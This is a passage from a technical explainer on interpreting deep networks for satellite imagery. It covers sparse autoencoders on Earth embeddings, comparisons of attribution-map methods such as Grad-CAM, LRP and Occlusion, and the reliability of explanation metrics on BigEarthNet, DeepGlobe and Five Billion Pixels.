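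The concept result also calls for caution. Obadic and colleagues first trained the network to arrange tiles in order of income, which raised its R² on the test tiles from 0.55 to 0.65. The tiles then lay roughly along a line from poor to rich. If pictures of vegetation fall near the rich end, the direction towards vegetation is nearly the same as the direction towards wealth, and S will be positive almost by definition. A positive S would then show where the network places vegetation, but the network may have no separate internal feature for it.

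Sparse autoencoders find candidate concepts without examples. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied them to two large satellite models, AlphaEarth and Tessera. These models describe each 10-metre pixel with a list of numbers called an embedding, 64 for AlphaEarth and 128 for Tessera, which other researchers use as input for their own predictions. The autoencoder rewrites an embedding e as a sum of a few fixed patterns from a large collection:

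```
e  ≈  b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₁₀₂₄d₁₀₂₄        with about 16 of the z's not zero
```

Here each d is a pattern, each z is its strength at that pixel, and b is a constant. Ideally, each pattern stands for one thing, such as water.

Benson and colleagues compared the patterns with published maps of 20 groups of concepts. A single number in the AlphaEarth embedding was typically related to 12 of the 20 groups. For one autoencoder, 88% of the patterns were related to at most one group. But the figure was 89% when they repeated the test with random patterns that training never adjusted.

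The reason is arithmetic. Benson and colleagues counted a pattern as related to water if its strength ranked a random water pixel above a random other pixel at least 65% of the time, with ties counting half. If a pattern is active on a fraction a of the water pixels and nowhere else, it does so with probability

```
a + (1 − a)/2  =  0.5 + a/2
```

To reach 0.65, a must be at least 0.3. But with 16 of 1,024 patterns active at a time, the average pattern is active on only 1.6% of pixels. Most patterns therefore match nothing, as was the case for 80% of the trained ones. Training did make the reconstruction far more accurate, leaving 2.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 22% for random patterns. This comparison applies the randomisation test to concepts instead of maps, and it shows that finding a pattern related only to water doesn't prove that the autoencoder has learned a good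 dictionary.

The patterns also describe the embedding, not a prediction made from it. If a linear model estimates wealth as c + w · e, pattern k contributes exactly zₖ(w · dₖ), and adding this up over every tile would show how much a water pattern moves the estimates. The part of the embedding that the autoencoder leaves out could still affect the estimates if the model gives it a large weight.

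With Tessera, a simpler audit is possible, because it computes each pixel's embedding without using the neighbouring pixels. A linear model that averages the embeddings over a tile gives the average of the estimates for its separate pixels. If 30% of a tile is water with an estimate of −0.6, and the rest is land with an estimate of 0.5, the tile's estimate is

```
0.3 × (−0.6) + 0.7 × 0.5  =  0.17
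```

It would be 0.5 if the water were land. Here the effect of the water follows directly from the model, without an attribution map. The remaining uncertainty is whether the land-use data place the shoreline correctly.

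## Five mapping methods tested on three satellite datasets

Researchers have judged most attribution maps of satellite images by eye. In *Opening the Black-Box*, Höhl, Obadic and colleagues (2024) reviewed explanation methods for satellite and aerial data. They found that over 90% of studies offered only anecdotal evidence, often a few arbitrary or hand-picked maps. Klotz and colleagues count about 200 studies, of which 16 measured how good their explanations were. The review itself gives 15, plus one survey of five crop experts.

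Klotz and colleagues then used ten metrics to score five mapping methods on three datasets, and also tested the metrics themselves. Some metrics gave random numbers a better score than any real map.

### Earlier comparisons

Hsu and Li (2023), in *Explainable GeoAI*, compared three methods on 826 images of eight landforms, including lakes, volcanoes and craters. Their VGG network classified 88% of the test images correctly. They then counted how many maps met each of several goals.

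| Goal | Images | Occlusion | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds several objects of one type | 73 | 30% | 71% | 79% |
| Matches the object's shape | 826 | 76% | 44% | 79% |
| Highlights the important region | 826 | 81% | 58% | 87% |
| Stays clear despite several high-contrast areas | 207 | 86% | 87% | 53% |
| Stays clear when object and surroundings look alike | 152 | 82% | 78% | 50% |

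Occlusion did badly on images with several objects because one visible volcano keeps the network's score high while the patch covers another. Grad-CAM captured shape poorly because its grid is coarse.

These goals assume that the network recognises a landform by the landform itself. In one image of sand dunes, Grad-CAM highlighted the ground around the dunes, which Hsu and Li treat as an error. But if the network recognised dunes by the surrounding desert, the map would be correct. The other two methods highlighted the dunes, which makes it more likely that Grad-CAM was wrong, but both compare the image with a black image, so they could be wrong for the same reason.

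In another image, of an erupting volcano near the sea, integrated gradients highlighted the coast as well as the volcano. Hsu and Li attribute this to the method's sensitivity to contrast. They are probably right, because covering the coast changed the score much less than covering the volcano's mouth. They recommend using several methods together, since none met every goal.

In *Evaluating explainable artificial intelligence methods for multi-label deep learning classification tasks*, Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos (2021) had already used measurements, not just judgement by eye, to compare ten methods on two land-cover datasets, BigEarthNet and SEN12MS. According to Höhl and colleagues, the pair measured how fast accuracy fell as they removed the highest-ranked parts of an image, how much a map changed when the image changed slightly, how long each method took, and how large each map's file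 was. File size stands in for simplicity, since a noisy map compresses badly.

Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos found Occlusion, Grad-CAM and LIME the most interpretable and reliable, but none of the three gives a detailed map. LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, hides many random combinations of them, and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs. Each patch's weight in that model is used as its importance.

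### Where satellite tiles differ from photographs

Klotz and colleagues argue that the methods and metrics rest on assumptions that hold for photographs but not for satellite tiles. A photograph usually shows one main object, such as a dog, against a background. In a satellite tile, every pixel belongs to some type of land, so there is no background in this sense. One tile often contains several types, and each can cover a large area with similar evidence for that type throughout.

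| Dataset | Region | Tile width | Bands | Land classes | Average classes per tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigEarthNet | Europe | 1.2 km | 10 | 19 | 2.95 |
| DeepGlobe | South and Southeast Asia | 60 m | 3 | 6 | 1.71 |
| Five Billion Pixels | China | 1 km | 4 | 24 | 2.61 |

They trained one network on each dataset to list every class in a tile, with a separate certainty for each class. They then drew maps with Occlusion, LIME, Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT. LRP, the method Binder and colleagues used, passes the score back layer by layer. DeepLIFT similarly passes back the difference between the outputs for the real image and for an all-zero baseline image.

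Occlusion can miss land cover that is too large for its patch to hide. Here the patch was 50 pixels wide, so it hid 17% of a BigEarthNet tile but less than 4% of a Five Billion Pixels tile. LIME has the same problem unless it covers most of its patches at once, and it tends to give all the patches nearly equal importance.

In LRP, the pixels' scores always add up to the network's output, so a large area gets less per pixel. In one DeepGlobe tile, the network was about equally certain of farmland and urban land, but the brightest farmland pixel had a score of 0.02 and the brightest urban pixel 0.18. The same would happen to a lake. If 4,000 pixels of water and 400 pixels of village each add 0.4 to an estimate, the average scores are

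```
lake:      0.4 / 4,000  =  0.0001 per pixel
village:   0.4 / 400    =  0.001  per pixel
```

The lake would look ten times fainter even though it contributes just as much. A dim lake in an LRP map is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores it. Adding up the scores over the whole lake would be a fairer measure of its contribution.

Klotz and colleagues cite a scene with five aeroplanes in which Grad-CAM located only one. They say it missed the others because it averages gradients over the whole image. But in the earlier two-corner example, averaging made the unused corner as bright as the used one, so averaging doesn't explain why an object would disappear. The missing aeroplanes probably also had weaker activations.

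### Five families of metrics

The ten metrics fall into five families. The last column gives how reliable each family's two metrics were in a separate test by Klotz and colleagues.

| Family | A map scores well if ... | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | it hardly changes when faint noise is added to the tile | 0.79 and 0.68 |
| Randomisation | it depends on the network's weights or on the chosen class | 0.68 and 0.60 |
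| Complexity | a few pixels have most of the importance | 0.63 and 0.57 |
| Faithfulness | covering the highlighted parts lowers the network's certainty | 0.60 and 0.56 |
| Localisation | the highlights lie inside the outline of the class | 0.52 and 0.51 |

Complexity metrics assume that a better map highlights fewer pixels, an assumption from photography that can fail for satellite images. Sparseness, one of these metrics, is 0 when every pixel is equally important and rises as importance concentrates in fewer pixels. For a DeepGlobe tile almost entirely covered by forest, the Occlusion map highlighted the forest evenly and scored 0.08, while the LRP map highlighted one small area and scored 0.47. Klotz and colleagues consider the LRP map misleading despite its better score. They judged this partly by eye, though, and the network may really have relied on one small area.

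Faithfulness metrics have the same weakness as Occlusion. In a tile dominated by farmland, Klotz and colleagues removed pixels from most to least important. The network's certainty of farmland was still 0.98 after they removed 10% of the pixels, and fell to 0.64 after 50% and 0.31 after 90%. The tiny change at 10% is weak evidence of whether the map ranked the pixels correctly, because the network could still identify farmland from the rest of the field.

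Removing the least important pixels first works better. If the map is right, the network's certainty should stay high until the end, because the best evidence is still there. With 90% of the pixels removed in this order, the certainty was 0.72 instead of 0.31. This order also treats small and large classes more evenly. When the most important pixels go first, a map of a small pond scores well just because the pond has few pixels to remove.

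### Testing the metrics

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for a trained network, so researchers can't check a metric against it. Klotz and colleagues instead used a framework called MetaQuantus to check whether each metric behaves consistently. They added noise to the image in one set of tests and to the network's weights in another. Both sets used minor noise, which leaves the predicted label unchanged, and disruptive noise, which changes it.

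A good metric should give nearly the same scores after minor noise and clearly different ones after disruptive noise. It should also rank the mapping methods in the same order after minor noise, and score a map lower after disruptive noise than before. Each check gives a number from 0 to 1, and the reliability score is the average of the four.

A useless metric can still do fairly well on this scale. If a metric gives every map the same score, its scores and rankings never change, so it passes both checks for minor noise and fails both for disruptive noise:

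```
(1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4  =  0.5
```

The localisation metrics, at 0.52 and 0.51, are therefore barely better than a metric that gives every map the same score. On a tile with only one land class, they give every map a perfect score, because the outline covers the whole tile and every highlight is inside it. This is the main reason Klotz and colleagues give for distrusting these metrics.

### Highlights inside and outside the class

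Top-K intersection, one of the localisation metrics, is the share of a map's K highest-ranked pixels that lie inside the outline of the class. On BigEarthNet, the five methods scored between 0.48 and 0.50, while maps of random numbers scored 0.47.

The random maps score this high because they scatter their top pixels evenly over the tile, so the expected share inside the outline equals the share of the tile that the class covers. A score of 0.47 means that the classes filled nearly half of their tiles on average. To compare datasets, one can work out how much of the distance between a random map and a perfect score the best method covered:

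```
gain over chance = (score − random score) / (1 − random score)
```

| Dataset | Random maps | Grad-CAM, the best method | Gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigEarthNet | 0.47 | 0.50 | 6% |
| DeepGlobe | 0.59 | 0.74 | 37% |
| Five Billion Pixels | 0.45 | 0.48 | 5% |

On Five Billion Pixels, LRP scored 0.43, slightly worse than the random maps.

Single-class tiles can't fully explain these results. They should be most common in DeepGlobe, which has the fewest classes per tile, but the methods beat chance most clearly there. Klotz and colleagues also point out that outlines can be wrong or out of date. Such errors may have lowered the scores on BigEarthNet, which takes its outlines from an existing land-cover product. But the gain over chance was just as small on Five Billion Pixels, where people drew the outlines by hand.

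The networks may also have used evidence outside the outlines. Ships usually appear with sea around them, so a network can learn to use the water as a sign of a ship. An accurate map would then highlight the water, and the metric would count this as a mistake. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether the mapping method is wrong, the outline is wrong, or the network relies on the object's surroundings.

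Top-K intersection isn't available for wealth or phone ownership, because nobody can outline the part of a tile that is "high phone ownership" the way they could outline a forest.

### How random maps score well

The next table gives more of the BigEarthNet results. Higher is better in every column.

| Map | Faithfulness estimate | Average sensitivity | Local Lipschitz estimate | Weight randomisation |
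|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.66 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Occlusion | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| LRP | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Random numbers | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

Average sensitivity is a robustness metric that measures how much a map changes, on average, when faint noise is added to the tile. Random maps scored 0.85 here, better than three of the five real methods, and they beat all five on the other two datasets. This seems odd, since a random map is completely new each time. But Klotz and colleagues explain that, over enough pixels, random numbers change by a fairly steady amount. Two independent maps with values between 0 and 1 differ by

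```
√(1/6)  ≈  0.41
```

per pixel, as a root mean square. A real map can change by more than this. Suppose that half of a map is fully bright and half is black, and a little noise makes the two halves swap. Every pixel then changes by 1, so the map counts as less stable than random numbers.

The local Lipschitz estimate uses the largest change instead of the average, relative to the size of the added noise. Its reliability score of 0.79 is the highest of the ten metrics, but it still ranked random maps above LIME on all three datasets and above Occlusion on DeepGlobe. On the two faithfulness metrics, which have much lower reliability scores, every real method beat the random maps on every dataset. Beating random maps is a minimal requirement, but the comparison suggests that a metric's reliability is a poor guide to how well it identifies meaningless maps.

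Klotz and colleagues similarly warn that reliability doesn't imply validity. Stability alone doesn't show that a map reflects the network, since a map that was always blank would be perfectly stable, and so would one that showed the lake's outline regardless of the network.

Random logit, one of the randomisation metrics, compares the map for the correct class with the map for another class and gives a high score if they differ. Random maps scored between 0.96 and 0.98, higher than any real method. Noise also scores best in the randomisation tests that Binder and colleagues criticised.

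### Black patches and dark tiles

In the farmland tile described earlier, a black rectangle over part of the field raised the network's certainty of "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99. Occlusion therefore gives the hidden part of the field a score of

```
0.90 − 0.99  =  −0.09
```

The map would show that farmland as evidence against farmland.

The network's certainty was still 0.38 with most of the tile covered, but this is weaker evidence of a fault because the visible part may have justified it. The network's certainty for an entirely black tile would be more informative.

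The answer would be the same for every such tile. If every pixel is zero, each filter in the first layer multiplies its weights by zero and adds its bias, so only the bias is left:

```
output of a filter on a black tile  =  0 × weights + bias  =  bias
```

The later layers depend only on those fixed numbers, so a network trained to estimate phone ownership gives the same estimate for every black tile, whichever village the tile is supposed to show. That estimate might be close to the national average or far from it. If preprocessing subtracts an average colour first, black becomes a different constant, but the output is still the same each time.

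Empty tiles in which software has filled missing data with zeros would get exactly this estimate. A night-time tile would probably get a similar one, changed a little by camera noise and any visible lights. Oughton and Mathur don't report running the network on a black image. One such run would show how large the problem could be and help to interpret the widespread highlights in their night-time tile.

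Klotz and colleagues recommend the mean value as a baseline because it is less likely to produce images unlike the training data. They tested how the baseline and the order of removal affect the reliability of one faithfulness metric on BigEarthNet:

| Replacement | Pixels removed first | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value | Least important | 0.75 |
| Mean value | Most important | 0.64 |
| Black | Most important | 0.61 |
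| Uniform | Most important | 0.58 |

Changing from black to the mean raised the reliability by only 0.03, while changing the order of removal raised it by 0.11. The order therefore mattered more in this test, although the test did not include black with the least important pixels removed first.

A patch filled with the mean colour has no texture, so in a satellite tile it could look like calm water or a bare field. Filling a lake or a cloud with land from a similar tile would be safer.

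Some networks may learn what missing content looks like. Höhl and colleagues describe work by Rußwurm and Körner on networks that identify crops from time series of satellite images. Gradient maps indicated that two types of network, transformers and LSTMs, ignored images in which clouds hid the ground. For those networks, a cloudy image might be a better baseline than a black one.

### What the results mean for a lake in a guided map

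Grad-CAM had the highest average score of the five methods, and Klotz and colleagues recommend it as a general starting point. They also recommend robustness and randomisation metrics for comparing methods, and advise using localisation metrics only where accurate outlines exist.

Speed is another advantage of Grad-CAM. The methods took between 0.12 and 28.63 seconds per map on a powerful graphics processor. At those speeds, maps for all 26,200 tiles in the phone-ownership study would take

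```
Grad-CAM:    26,200 ×  0.12 s  ≈  52 minutes
Occlusion:   26,200 ×  2.04 s  ≈  15 hours
LIME:        26,200 × 28.63 s  ≈  8.7 days
```

The recommendation needs some caution. One study in Höhl and colleagues' review used similar metrics and found that Grad-CAM maps had low faithfulness, although they responded to changes in the weights and labels. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that Grad-CAM can also highlight parts of an image that have no effect on the output. Klotz and colleagues averaged each score over 1,024 tiles, which can hide a bad map of one unusual tile.

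Researchers can use synthetic data to test maps against a known answer. Höhl and colleagues describe an artificial climate dataset built from a known formula, so researchers can calculate how much each input should contribute. They found no comparison of mapping methods on synthetic satellite images. Hammoud, Gizzini and Ghandour (2026) present a framework that extends evaluation to explanations of semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel.

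Klotz and colleagues didn't test guided backpropagation, so their scores don't directly apply to the lake in the phone-ownership map. Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos included guided backpropagation among their ten methods but didn't judge it one of the three most reliable.

Judging by the earlier evidence, guided backpropagation would probably score well on robustness, because its maps hardly changed when Nie and colleagues altered a photograph enough to change the predicted class. It would probably score badly on random logit, because its maps for different classes are so similar. Random logit is also one of the fastest metrics to compute, at 0.03 seconds per tile once the maps exist. Applying it to the Malawian lake would take two guided backpropagation maps, one for the highest bin of phone ownership and one for the lowest. If the two were nearly identical, the bright lake couldn't be evidence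 for either bin.
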